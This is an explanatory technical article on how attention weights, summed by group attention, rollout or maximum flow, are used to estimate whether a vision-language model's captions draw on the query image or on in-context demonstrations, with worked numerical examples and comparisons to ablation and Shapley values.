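# Measuring through attention how images and demonstrations influence the text a vision-language model generates

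## How a vision-language model uses demonstrations to write a caption

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. One of its standard tasks is captioning, which means writing a sentence that describes a photograph. Many of these models can also pick up a task from solved examples in the prompt, without any change to their parameters (the numbers set by training). Researchers call this in-context learning. For captioning, a user shows the model a few photographs with captions, then one without, and the model continues the pattern by writing the missing caption. Each solved example is called a demonstration, or shot, so a 4-shot prompt contains four of them. The photograph without a caption is called the query image.

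The words of the new caption may describe the query image or repeat phrases from the captions in the prompt, and someone who sees only the output often can't tell which. The model's attention component computes numerical weights between parts of the input. Researchers have added up these weights to estimate how much a caption draws on the image and how much on the demonstrations. The meaning of these sums depends on the model's architecture, and two architectures are common.

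### A 2-shot prompt, token by token

A language model handles text as tokens: units from a fixed vocabulary, each a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next one. To write a sentence it picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the input and repeats, as Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, explains for beginners. Images add a condition to this procedure and otherwise leave it alone. Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022), in *Flamingo*, the DeepMind paper behind one of the two constructions, write the probability of a text *y* given images *x* as

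$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} p(y_\ell \mid y_{<\ell},\, x_{\leq \ell})$$

where $y_\ell$ is the text token at position ℓ, $y_{<\ell}$ is all the text before it and $x_{\leq \ell}$ is the set of images that precede it.

*OpenFlamingo* (Gao, Awadalla and colleagues, 2023), an open reproduction of Flamingo, formats each captioning demonstration as an image marker, the word "Output" with a colon, the caption, and a marker that closes the chunk. For example, the demonstrations might be photographs of a dog and of some boats, and the query image might show a red bus. If we count every word and punctuation mark as one token (real vocabularies split some words) and put Flamingo's opening marker in front, the prompt is as follows.

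| Position | Tokens |
|---|---|
| 1 | marker that opens the sequence |
| 2 | image marker (the dog) |
| 3–4 | Output · : |
| 5–10 | A · dog · on · a · beach · . |
| 11 | marker that closes the chunk |
| 12 | image marker (the boats) |
| 13–14 | Output · : |
| 15–20 | Two · boats · in · a · harbour · . |
| 21 | marker that closes the chunk |
| 22 | image marker (the bus, the query image) |
| 23–24 | Output · : |
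| 25 onwards | the caption that the model generates |

The calculation at position 24 yields the probabilities for position 25, where the caption starts. Once the model has a token at position 25, the calculation there yields the probabilities for position 26, and so on. Gao and colleagues keep the three most probable partial captions at each step and stop at 20 tokens, or sooner if the model produces the closing marker. A ten-word caption therefore comes from at least ten calculations, each with its own attention weights, so reporting the attention behind a caption requires choosing which calculations to include.

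The wording of the prompt varies between models. In *What do vision-language models see in the context?*, dos Santos, Colombini and Avila (2025) tested models such as LLaVA and Idefics2 and put "Describe this image." between each image and its caption. For Flamingo, Alayrac and colleagues got their "0-shot" scores from a prompt that still contained two demonstrations, with the images removed but the captions kept, and Gao and colleagues follow them. When Alayrac and colleagues designed this baseline in 2022, they found that with a single caption in the prompt, the output leaned towards that caption and performance suffered badly.

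### What an attention weight is

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in the 9-billion-parameter Flamingo), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that revise them. The vector at one position after a given layer is that position's hidden state. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer layer, which nearly all these models use. It has an attention step, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately.

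In the attention step, the layer multiplies every hidden state by three learned matrices and so gets three new vectors per position: a query, a key and a value. (The query vector has nothing to do with the query image. Every position has one.) The dot product of one position's query with another position's key gives a score for that pair. With all queries, keys and values stacked into matrices *Q*, *K* and *V*, the step is

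$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key vector, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing with that number. The softmax exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials in its row, so the weights in a row are positive and add up to 1.

An attention weight is the proportion of a position's value vector that is mixed into the output, and it doesn't measure what that vector contains. Suppose one position has scores of 2, 1 and 0 with three others. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the three value vectors are (0.1, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 2), the output is about (1.05, 0.18). The first position has the largest weight but contributes only 0.07 of the 1.05, while the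 second contributes 0.98, so ranking the positions by weight would misidentify the largest contributor.

Each layer has several attention heads that run in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. The layer concatenates their outputs and multiplies the result by another learned matrix, so equal attention weights in two heads can have different effects on the hidden state. The language model in the 9-billion-parameter Flamingo has 40 layers of 32 heads, so a single pass over the prompt produces 1,280 attention matrices.

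Three further parts of the layer matter for anyone who wants to trace a caption back to its input.

The causal mask sets the attention score from any position to a later one to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a weight of zero. Position 24 can attend to positions 1 to 24. The word "dog" at position 6 can't attend to the later query image of the bus, so its hidden states are the same whichever query image follows.

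The residual connection adds each step's output to its input vector, so *x* becomes *x* + Sublayer(*x*), which Vaswani and colleagues then rescale. The information already at a position passes to higher layers through this connection, and attention weights do not measure this contribution.

The feed-forward block computes $\max(0,\, xW_1+b_1)W_2+b_2$ at each position. It doesn't move information between positions, but it can strengthen some of the information that attention has brought in and cancel the rest. The attention matrices don't record these changes.

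### Images through a separate door: Flamingo, OpenFlamingo, IDEFICS

A second network, the vision encoder, turns a photograph into vectors that the language model can use. A common type cuts the image into small squares, for instance 16 by 16 pixels, makes one vector per square, and then uses its own attention layers to exchange information between them. The resulting vectors are called visual tokens. A visual token from the top left corner may therefore carry information from elsewhere in the picture, so the attention weight on a token only loosely measures attention to that region. Flamingo adds a module that compresses every image, whatever its size, into 64 visual tokens that don't correspond to fixed places in the image.

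Flamingo starts from a finished, text-only language model, freezes it, and inserts new layers between the old ones. In a new layer the queries come from the text positions while the keys and values come from the visual tokens. This arrangement is cross-attention; where queries, keys and values all come from one sequence, the term is self-attention. The output goes through a gate before it joins the hidden state *h*:

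$$h' = h + \tanh(\alpha)\cdot \text{CrossAttention}(h, v)$$

where *v* stands for the visual tokens. The gate parameter α is one learned number per layer. It starts at 0, so that at the beginning of training the images contribute nothing and the language model behaves exactly as before. In the 3-billion-parameter Flamingo the gates opened quickly, and they tended to open wider in deeper layers, though Alayrac and colleagues caution that the size of the signal before the gate may also vary with depth. A cross-attention weight of 0.5 behind a nearly closed gate does less than the same weight behind an open one. OpenFlamingo-9B has one of these gated layers at every fourth layer of its language model.

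A further mask restricts which images each text token can attend to. Alayrac and colleagues define a function φ(ℓ) that gives, for text position ℓ, the number of the last image before it, and the token at ℓ cross-attends only to that image. In the example, the text at positions 3 to 11 attends to the dog, positions 13 to 21 to the boats, and position 23 onwards, including every word of the new caption, to the bus. *Understanding and Improving In-Context Learning on Vision-language Models* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2023) shows the resulting matrix for two demonstrations and a query, where each row of text has one filled block, under its own image. The dog and the boats can therefore influence the new caption only through the text tokens that accompany them. The Flamingo team chose this restriction because it let them train on at most five images per sequence and then prompt with 32, and because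 it outperformed cross-attention to all earlier images.

Position 24, the colon before the caption, has a row in two kinds of attention matrix. In the language model's self-attention, the row's weights over text positions 1 to 24 sum to 1. In the cross-attention layers, its weights over the 64 visual tokens of the bus photograph also sum to 1. Those 64 weights would still sum to 1 if the photograph were blank, or if the model went on to copy "Two boats in a harbour" word for word. So neither matrix measures the image's influence relative to that of the captions. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Unveiling Effective In-Context Configurations for Image Captioning*, a study of OpenFlamingo and IDEFICS at 9 billion parameters. They estimated the image's influence indirectly, from runs with and without the query image.

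Readers are likely to mistake the image markers at positions 2, 12 and 22 of the self-attention matrix for the images themselves. Each marker is a vocabulary item that starts with the same vector for every photograph, so weight on position 22 is weight on a text token that marks the image's place.

### Images in the same queue: LLaVA, Idefics2, Qwen-VL

The other design puts images and text into the same input sequence. LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li et al., 2023), multiplies each vector from the vision encoder by a learned matrix *W* to give it the same number of dimensions as a word's vector, then places the results among the word vectors. The language model then processes visual and text tokens with the same self-attention.

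Models differ in how many visual tokens they keep. *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) describes three versions of the connecting step: LLaVA keeps one token per patch, Qwen2.5-VL merges each group of four neighbouring patches, and Idefics2 compresses all the patches with a module like Flamingo's. *What matters when building vision-language models?* (Laurençon, Tronchon and colleagues, 2024) reports that Idefics2 reduces 729 tokens per image to 64, while DeepSeek-VL, which doesn't compress, uses 576.

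In the example prompt, Idefics2 would replace the three image markers with 192 visual tokens, 64 per image. With the 21 text tokens, that makes 213 positions. In each head, the colon before the caption has a single row of 213 attention weights, which add up to 1 across all three photographs and the text. Within one head, attention to an image can therefore be compared directly with attention to the captions, by summing the weights in the 64 columns for the bus photograph and those in the 12 columns for caption words. In this way, dos Santos and colleagues could plot attention by token type for Idefics2 and LLaVA.

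The number of tokens still affects the result. If the colon spread its attention evenly across tokens, the bus image would receive 30% and the two captions together 5.6%. With 576 tokens per image, the bus image would receive 33% and the captions 0.7%. The captions' share would fall by a factor of eight even though the head weights every token equally in both cases.

IDEFICS and Idefics2 are easy to confuse because of their names, but they handle images differently. *OBELICS* (2023) introduced IDEFICS, a Flamingo-like model with cross-attention, in sizes of 9 and 80 billion parameters. Idefics2, from 2024, puts images in the text sequence. A finding about one model's attention weights therefore can't be applied to the other without further justification.

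*Building and better understanding vision-language models* (Laurençon, Marafioti and colleagues, 2024) reports that most new models had moved to the shared sequence by 2024, with Llama 3-V as a prominent exception. The comparison in the Idefics2 paper suggests why. With the language model and vision encoder frozen, cross-attention averaged 66.7 over four 4-shot benchmarks and the shared sequence averaged 60.3. With light additional training of both networks, the shared sequence scored higher, at 69.5 against 67.3 for cross-attention.

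Qwen3-VL, a newer model, supplies image information to its language model in two ways, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). It places visual tokens in the sequence as usual, and it also adds features from three levels of the vision encoder directly to the hidden states of the first three language-model layers. The language model's attention weights don't control that addition. Later text still draws on the image positions through attention, so the attention matrix remains readable, but a weight on an image position now covers information supplied in both ways.

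Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, separated the routes by recolouring one object in a photograph for one route only and then asking the model for its colour. In Qwen3-VL at 8 and 32 billion parameters, recolouring on the ordinary input route changed 65 to 74% of the answers, and recolouring on the later-layer route changed none. In the older DeepStack-L-Vicuna-7B, which inspired the design, recolouring on the input route changed 5% of the answers and recolouring on the later-layer route changed 63%. Each question was about a single photograph, with no demonstrations in the prompt. Even so, attention alone may not show which route an answer came from, because two models could put the same weight on the same image positions and use different routes.

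### Why captions, and how researchers score them

Captioning suits this kind of measurement because each demonstration consists of one image and one text. Li and colleagues write a prompt as a set of image-caption pairs $E = \{(I_1, c_1), \ldots, (I_n, c_n)\}$ and the new caption as $c = M(\hat{I} \mid E)$, where *M* is the model and $\hat{I}$ is the query image. Apart from a few fixed words such as "Output:", all the demonstration text is caption. In visual question answering, each demonstration has both a question and an answer, so a measure of attention to "the text" combines the two.

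Li and colleagues also chose captioning because a range of automatic metrics can score captions. They used COCO, a collection of photographs with five human-written captions each.

CIDEr compares the word sequences in a generated caption with those in human captions of the same photograph, and a higher score is better. OpenFlamingo-9B scores 79.5 on COCO with 0 shots, 89.0 with 4 and 99.5 with 32. Stock phrases common in human captions can raise the score, and a phrase copied from a demonstration raises it as much as the same phrase based on the picture.

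CLIPScore doesn't require a human-written caption. It uses the CLIP model to turn the photograph and the generated caption into vectors, and measures the cosine of the angle between them. CLIP was trained to match images with their texts overall, so one wrong detail in a caption may lower its score very little.

CHAIR counts hallucinated objects, which are objects that a caption mentions but the photograph doesn't contain. It identifies them by checking the caption against human captions and labelled outlines of the objects in the photograph. CHAIRi is the fraction of mentioned objects that are hallucinated, and CHAIRs is the fraction of captions with at least one hallucinated object. Lower scores are better for both.

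## Ways to add up attention across layers

One pass over a prompt can produce more than a thousand attention matrices. To compare the query image with the demonstrations' captions, a researcher has to reduce these matrices to one number for the image and one for the captions. Papers use the term "attention flow" for several different ways of doing this. The simplest, group attention, sums the weights from the output to the image tokens in each layer, then averages the sums across layers. Attention rollout multiplies the matrices of successive layers, so it also counts information that reaches the output through an intermediate position. Maximum attention flow treats the weights as pipe capacities and finds the most that could pass between the output and a given input token.

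Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed rollout and maximum flow for text models in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, and called only the maximum-flow method "attention flow". The distinction matters because the methods can rank two inputs differently by influence, even when they start from the same attention weights.

In the formulas below, $A^{(\ell)}$ is the attention matrix of layer ℓ averaged over its heads, $A^{(\ell)}_{ij}$ is the weight that position *i* gives position *j*, *d* is the number of layers and *n* is the number of tokens. The formulas suit models that put images and text in one sequence, such as LLaVA and Idefics2.

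### Group attention

Let *G* be a group of tokens, for example the 64 visual tokens of the query image, and let *T* be the positions from which the model generates the caption. The group attention in layer ℓ, and its average over layers, are

$$g_\ell(G)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\sum_{j\in G}A^{(\ell)}_{tj},\qquad \bar g(G)=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{\ell=1}^{d}g_\ell(G)$$

This takes little compute. For one output position in a 32-layer model with a 1,046-token prompt, it requires reading 33,472 attention weights. Dos Santos and colleagues use this kind of method for their plots.

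*MINT* (2025) applies the same idea to four groups: the system prompt, the image, the question, and the words generated so far. It leaves out the first generated token, which has no earlier output to attend to. In the model it studied, most attention went to the image in the first layer and to the question in the second. From the third layer on, the image received almost none. An average over layers would hide this pattern. If the image got 0.6 of the attention in the first of 32 layers and 0.02 in each of the others, its average would be about 0.04, the same as if it got 0.04 in every layer.

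Researchers also have to choose whether to sum or average attention over the tokens in a group. Suppose the query image receives 0.30 over 64 tokens and the demonstrations' captions receive 0.24 over 12. The image has the larger sum, but the captions have a mean of 0.020 per token, about four times the image's 0.005. Both comparisons are correct, so a paper that reports only "more attention to the image" leaves it unclear whether it means the sum or the mean.

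The choice of *T* matters too. Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2026), in *DEX-AR*, discuss the sentence "The young woman is wearing a floral dress", in which "woman", "floral" and "dress" refer to the picture while "the" and "is" mostly serve the grammar. Averaging over all the words dilutes the picture's contribution to those three. Their method uses gradients to give more weight to words that depend on the image.

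Group attention labels each position by its input token, but after the first layer, the hidden state at an image position may already contain information from other positions. In LLaVA or Idefics2, the visual tokens of the query image come after the demonstrations and can attend to their captions. A large weight on the query image in layer 20 may therefore also pass on information from the captions. This doesn't happen in Flamingo, because its visual tokens never attend to text.

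### Attention rollout

Rollout tries to correct those labels by following information back to the input. Suppose the output position gives an image position a weight of 0.7 in layer 2, and the image position gives a caption token a weight of 0.5 in layer 1. Rollout assigns this path from output to caption a weight of 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, then adds the weights of all other paths from the output position to that caption token. Matrix multiplication computes this sum without listing each path.

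The paths have to include the residual connection, which carries a position's own hidden state up to the next layer. Abnar and Zuidema write the update as

$$V_{\ell+1}=V_\ell+W_{att}V_\ell=(W_{att}+I)V_\ell$$

where *V* holds the values at all positions, $W_{att}$ is the attention matrix and *I* is the identity matrix. Each row of $W_{att}+I$ adds up to 2, and halving it makes the row add up to 1 again. The corrected matrix and the rollout are then

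$$\hat A^{(\ell)}=0.5A^{(\ell)}+0.5I,\qquad R=\hat A^{(d)}\hat A^{(d-1)}\cdots\hat A^{(1)}$$

The row of *R* for the output position gives a share to each input token, and the shares add up to 1.

The two halves in this formula reflect the assumption that, in every layer, the attention step contributes as much as everything already present at the position. The formula also leaves out the value matrices, the feed-forward blocks and the normalization steps. In *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) analyse rollout as a product of matrices. They treat it as a diagnostic of how attention passes information along, not as a causal explanation of the model.

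Abnar and Zuidema give the number of steps as proportional to $dn^2$, for $d$ layers and $n$ tokens. With 32 layers and 1,046 tokens, that is about 3.5 × 10⁷ steps, which a laptop handles easily. This estimate fits a calculation that follows a single output position, multiplying one row by one matrix per layer. Multiplying the full matrices in the ordinary way takes about $dn^3$ steps, or 3.7 × 10¹⁰.

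A caption needs one such row per generated token. Because of the causal mask, earlier rows don't change as the caption grows, so the attention matrices from the last step also contain the rows for all earlier steps.

### Maximum attention flow

For the maximum-flow method, draw one node for each position after each layer, with layer 0 as the input. A pipe connects node (ℓ, *i*) to node (ℓ−1, *k*), and its capacity is $\hat A^{(\ell)}_{ik}$. The flow between output position *o* at the top and input token *j* at the bottom is

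$$F(j)=\max_f\ \sum_k f\big((d,o)\to(d-1,k)\big)$$

subject to two conditions. No pipe may carry more than its capacity, and at every node except the two ends, what comes in must equal what goes out.

A single path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe allows. In the earlier example, the path with weights of 0.7 and 0.5 can carry 0.5, whereas rollout gives it 0.35. Paths that share a pipe compete for its capacity, so one can't simply add up what each could carry alone. Abnar and Zuidema describe the result as the maximum possibility for a token's identity to reach the higher layers, which is an upper limit under their model of attention. They found that this method spreads importance over a set of tokens, whereas rollout tends to single out a few.

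The calculation takes a lot of computation. Abnar and Zuidema give a worst-case bound proportional to $d^2n^4$, where $d$ is the number of layers and $n$ is the number of tokens. This is about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ for 32 layers and 1,046 tokens, and doubling the prompt multiplies it by 16. Small problems run quickly. Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, needed between 1.4 and 2.1 seconds per calculation for a seven-word prompt in the 12-layer GPT-2. For larger problems, they suggest skipping layers, averaging neighbouring layers, or merging tokens into groups. But a photograph alone can add 576 tokens, and Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *ATMAN*, ruled out the method for large language models because it needs too much computation.

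Metzger and colleagues also extended the network to models with cross-attention by adding pipes from the encoder's final layer to every decoder layer. One could build a similar network for Flamingo, but their construction does not account for Flamingo's learned gates.

### One prompt measured four ways

The methods can give different results even with a three-token prompt and a two-layer model. The tokens, in order, are a demonstration's caption *c*, the query image *v* and the output position *o*. The rows below give the weights on *c*, *v* and *o*.

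| Attending position | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| *c* | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| *v* | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| *o* | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) |

The caption comes first, so the causal mask lets it attend only to itself. The image position puts half of its attention on the caption. The output position attends mostly to the caption in layer 1 and mostly to the image in layer 2.

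**Layer average.** The caption gets (0.6 + 0.1)/2 = 0.35 and the image gets (0.2 + 0.7)/2 = 0.45. The image leads.

**Rollout without residuals.** The output's row in layer 2 is (0.1, 0.7, 0.2). Multiplying it by the layer-1 matrix gives

- caption: 0.1 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.57
- image: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.39

and 0.04 for the output position itself. The caption leads now, because half of the 0.7 that went to the image position in layer 2 traces back to the caption.

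**Rollout with residuals.** The correction 0.5*A* + 0.5*I* turns row *v* into (0.25, 0.75, 0). Row *o* becomes (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) in layer 1 and (0.05, 0.35, 0.6) in layer 2. The products are

- caption: 0.05 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.3175
- image: 0.35 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.3225

with 0.36 left at the output position. The image is ahead by half a percentage point.

**Maximum flow.** With the same corrected weights as capacities, each route takes the smaller of its two pipes:

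- caption: min(0.05, 1) + min(0.35, 0.25) + min(0.6, 0.3) = 0.60
- image: min(0.35, 0.75) + min(0.6, 0.1) = 0.45

The caption leads again. These values come from separate calculations and needn't add up to 1.

| Measure | Caption | Image | Image ÷ caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer average | 0.35 | 0.45 | 1.29 |
| Rollout without residuals | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Rollout with residuals | 0.3175 | 0.3225 | 1.02 |
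| Maximum flow | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

A ratio of image attention to caption attention, such as VCAR, could therefore be above or below 1 depending on the method, even if the model stays the same. The example can't show which method is best, because its three tokens are invented and have no true influence to compare against. To find out, researchers need a real model and some independent measure of what its output depended on.

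### How the measures compare with ablation

Abnar and Zuidema trained a small text encoder (6 layers, 8 heads, hidden states of 128 numbers) to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural, which it did with 96% accuracy. After "the key to the cabinets", the verb should be singular to agree with "key", so a good attention measure should give "key" a high score. To estimate each word's influence, they replaced the word with an "unknown" token and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer, a form of ablation they call blank-out. They then computed the rank correlation between these changes and each attention measure over 2,000 test sentences.

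| Measure | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Maximum flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In the last layer, rollout and maximum flow do far better than raw attention, scoring 0.71 and 0.70 against 0.29. But raw attention in the first layer does about as well as either, at 0.69, because each position still holds its own token and nothing needs to be traced back. Scores also vary a lot between sentences, with standard deviations in layer 6 of 0.22 to 0.24 for the two cumulative measures and 0.39 for raw attention. The table has no row for attention averaged over all layers, the usual form of group attention, so we can't tell how well that would have done.

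Abnar and Zuidema repeated the test with input gradients, which measure how much the output changes when a token's vector changes slightly. In the last layer, maximum flow reached 0.61, rollout 0.54 and raw attention 0.46, a much smaller gap than before.

The advantage nearly vanished in DistilBERT, a compact pretrained text encoder used to classify the sentiment of film reviews. None of the three measures had a correlation with gradients above 0.14 in any reported layer. In the last layer, the correlation was 0.14 for maximum flow, 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention, on 100 samples with standard deviations of about 0.2. I give this result more weight than the first because DistilBERT is closer to the models people want to explain, although it is still an encoder that reads text in both directions.

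### Rollout on an image-text decoder

Deiseroth and colleagues tested rollout on MAGMA, a 6-billion-parameter model much more like the ones used for captioning. MAGMA puts image vectors and text in one sequence and generates text under a causal mask. They gave it a photograph followed by "This is a picture of" and the name of an object in the photograph, then collected the rollout shares from the positions of that name back to the 144 image tokens. The test covered 27,871 photographs in which human annotators had outlined the object. Each prompt contained one photograph and no demonstrations.

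Precision was the fraction of the total relevance score that fell inside the outline. Recall was the average score inside the outline, after all scores were divided by the highest one in the picture. Rollout got 43.6 for precision and 1.3 for recall. AtMan, the paper's own method, turns down the attention to one token and to similar tokens, then measures how much less likely the object's name becomes. It got 65.5 for precision and 15.7 for recall in the main results, though an appendix gives the recall as 13.7.

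A precision of 43.6 is lower than a map that gave every patch the same score would have reached, which is about 56, because the outlines covered 56% of the picture on average. Recall was very low because rollout put large peaks on the last two image patches, and dividing by those peaks pushed all other values towards zero. Deiseroth and colleagues suspected that the causal mask was responsible. Removing the last patch raised the evaluation scores, but it also removed any attribution to that patch that might have been correct.

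The outlines show where the object is, but a model may identify a boat partly from the water around it. A method could therefore score lower here for correctly showing what the model used. That doesn't explain two bright patches in the same corner of every photograph. Rollout also did poorly on text. On questions about short passages, with the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, its precision was 23.1, compared with 73.7 for AtMan.

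### The dispute over Shapley values

Blank-out has a weakness that matters for demonstrations. Suppose two captions in the prompt both contain "a man riding" and the model copies the phrase. Deleting either caption alone may change nothing, because the other still supplies the words, and both would get a score of zero. The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, handles such cases better. It treats the inputs as players who join a team one at a time, and gives player *i* its average contribution over all *n*! orders of joining:

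$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\Big[v\big(P_i^R\cup\{i\}\big)-v\big(P_i^R\big)\Big]$$

Here $P_i^R$ is the set of players who come before *i* in order *R*, and *v* is the payoff a team achieves. Two players who always contribute equally receive equal values (symmetry), a player who never contributes receives nothing, and the values add up to the whole team's payoff. The exact calculation covers $2^n$ teams, which is too many to compute for a prompt of ordinary length.

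In *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) claimed that maximum flow avoids this problem. They treated the tokens of one layer as players and the total flow as the payoff. They argued that blocking one token doesn't affect the flow through the others, because tokens in the same layer aren't connected to each other. Each token would then add the same amount to the payoff whichever group of players it joins, and that amount is its Shapley value. They also proved that raw attention weights can't be Shapley values except in degenerate cases, and said that a small extension of the proof covers rollout.

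Metzger and colleagues objected to the step about blocking because tokens in one layer can compete for a later pipe even when nothing connects them directly. In their counterexample, two tokens each have a pipe of capacity 0.5 to a third node, whose only onward pipe also has capacity 0.5. Either token alone can send 0.5 through that pipe, but both together can still send only 0.5, so what the second token adds depends on whether the first is already there. A solver might also split the 0.5 unevenly between the two tokens, which would break symmetry.

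In the three-token prompt, the caption alone reaches a flow of 0.60 and the image alone 0.45, but their joint maximum is only 0.80 because both use the pipe of capacity 0.35 from the output to the image position in layer 2. Many solutions reach this maximum, including one that gives the caption 0.60 and the image 0.20, and another that gives the caption 0.35 and the image 0.45. Which input gets the larger share therefore depends on which solution the software returns. The actual Shapley values for this payoff, which average over both orders of joining, are 0.475 for the caption and 0.325 for the image.

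Metzger and colleagues avoid the competition by running a separate calculation for each token and defining a team's payoff as the sum of its members' flows. Each flow is then a Shapley value. They rightly call this correspondence trivial, since any list of numbers gives the Shapley values of a game in which a team's payoff is the sum of its members' numbers.

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, confirmed that maximum-flow problems often have more than one solution in practice. They added a penalty that grows as the flow in a pipe approaches its limits. This makes the problem strictly convex, so it has exactly one solution, and they proved that the resulting scores are Shapley values. They tested the method on text classification. Their software handles encoder-only models but not yet the decoders that write captions.

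This repairs the mathematics, but the payoff that the players divide is still the total flow through a graph of attention weights. Explaining why the model wrote "a red bus" would require the payoff to be the probability of those words, and none of these proofs connects the flow to that probability. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky noted a related limit, that their payoff doesn't reflect whether the prediction is correct.

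### Why cumulative measures favour early tokens

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and maximum flow only on encoders without a causal mask. At the end of their paper, they warned that both methods would be biased towards the first tokens in a decoder, and that anyone applying them there should first correct for how many positions each token can attend to.

The small example shows why. The first token can attend only to itself, so its row is (1, 0, 0) in every layer, and any share that rollout moves to that position stays there. Every other position passes some of its share to earlier positions, and no share moves back to later ones.

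This effect can be seen by giving every layer the weights of layer 2, so that the output attends to the image seven times as strongly as to the caption in every layer. With an adjustable attention weight λ, the residual correction makes each layer's matrix (1−λ)*I* + λ*A*. Setting λ = 1 ignores the residual connection, and λ = 0.5 is the standard correction. Each cell below gives the rollout shares of the caption and the image, and the remaining share stays at the output position.

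| Layers | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.86 / 0.14 | 0.43 / 0.44 | 0.05 / 0.23 |
| 8 | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.79 / 0.19 | 0.14 / 0.35 |
| 32 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.64 / 0.29 |

At 32 layers, the standard correction assigns practically all of the influence to the caption. Group attention, computed from the same weights, would give 0.7 for the image and 0.1 for the caption.

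Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that this is general for models built only from causal attention. If the learned matrices stay bounded, the first token's cumulative share tends to 1 as layers are added. The share of any later token *j* after *t* layers is at most

$$C\,\big(1-(j-1)\varepsilon\big)^t$$

for constants *C* and ε between 0 and 1, a limit that falls faster the later the token stands. The cause is the softmax, which never gives an allowed position a weight of exactly zero, so a little always leaks backwards. Restricting each token to a window of recent ones slows the collapse and doesn't prevent it.

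Positional encodings, which give a model the positions of tokens, have the opposite effect. One type, ALiBi, subtracts an amount *m* from the attention score for each token of distance, which favours recent tokens within a layer. Wu and colleagues find that, over *t* layers, the cumulative share of attention peaks about $t/(e^m-1)$ tokens back. With *m* = 0.1 and 32 layers, the peak is about 300 tokens back. It moves further back with more layers and closer with a larger *m*.

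They also trained small attention-only networks on a task that resembles a prompt with demonstrations, in which the network sees eight labelled items and then labels a new one. When the same item appeared in two positions and a different one was marked as correct each time, deeper networks favoured the earlier position more. So the tendency can show up in a network's answers as well as in rollout calculations. However, those networks were tiny, and large language models don't behave as we would expect from the theorem.

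Metzger and colleagues had already seen the bias in maximum flow. They rescaled their flows so that a decoder with equal weights everywhere would give every token the same score. Even so, the first token contributed most in GPT-2 and in the dialogue model DialoGPT, whatever the text. They suspected that DialoGPT's result came from its training data, which was short Reddit posts. Causal masking could explain the result in both models. Sink tokens, which receive a lot of attention but contribute little content, may add to the effect.

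### Measured residual weights

If the first token doesn't really dominate large models, something in the standard rollout must be off. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, traced the error to the fixed value of λ. They measure it in each layer instead:

$$\lambda_\ell=\frac{\|X^{(\ell)}\|+\|\text{Attn}\|-\|X^{(\ell-1)}\|}{2\,\|X^{(\ell)}\|}$$

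where $X^{(\ell-1)}$ and $X^{(\ell)}$ are the hidden states before and after the attention step, Attn is what that step adds, and the bars denote length. If the hidden state has length 10 and the attention step adds a vector of length 2 at right angles to it, λ comes to 0.11. The standard correction would put it at 0.5 and so overstate the mixing between positions more than fourfold.

Herasimchyk and colleagues tested three settings of λ in ten language models, from 3 to 176 billion parameters, on three collections of text. For each of the 30 combinations of model and text collection, they compared how rollout spreads influence over 256 positions with the influence measured by gradients. The distance between the two is how far the influence predicted by rollout would have to move along the prompt to match the gradient measurement, where 1 is the full length of the prompt. The standard correction,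 λ = 0.5, barely reduced the average distance, from 0.62 with λ = 1 to 0.60. Using measured values of λ reduced it to 0.09.

The result also held with blank-out in place of gradients, with an average of 0.10 compared with 0.63 for λ = 0.5. Blank-out and gradients differ from each other by 0.06, so there is little room for improvement. At 2,048 tokens, the measured values were still best for every model, but the margin was slim for three of the smaller ones. BLOOM at 7 billion parameters, for example, had 0.14 compared with 0.15 for the standard correction. The researchers also scaled the output of the attention step up or down by 20% in six models, and rollout correctly predicted the direction of the change in early and late influence in all 24 comparisons.

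The measured profiles were mostly U-shaped. Tokens at the start and the end had more influence than those in between.

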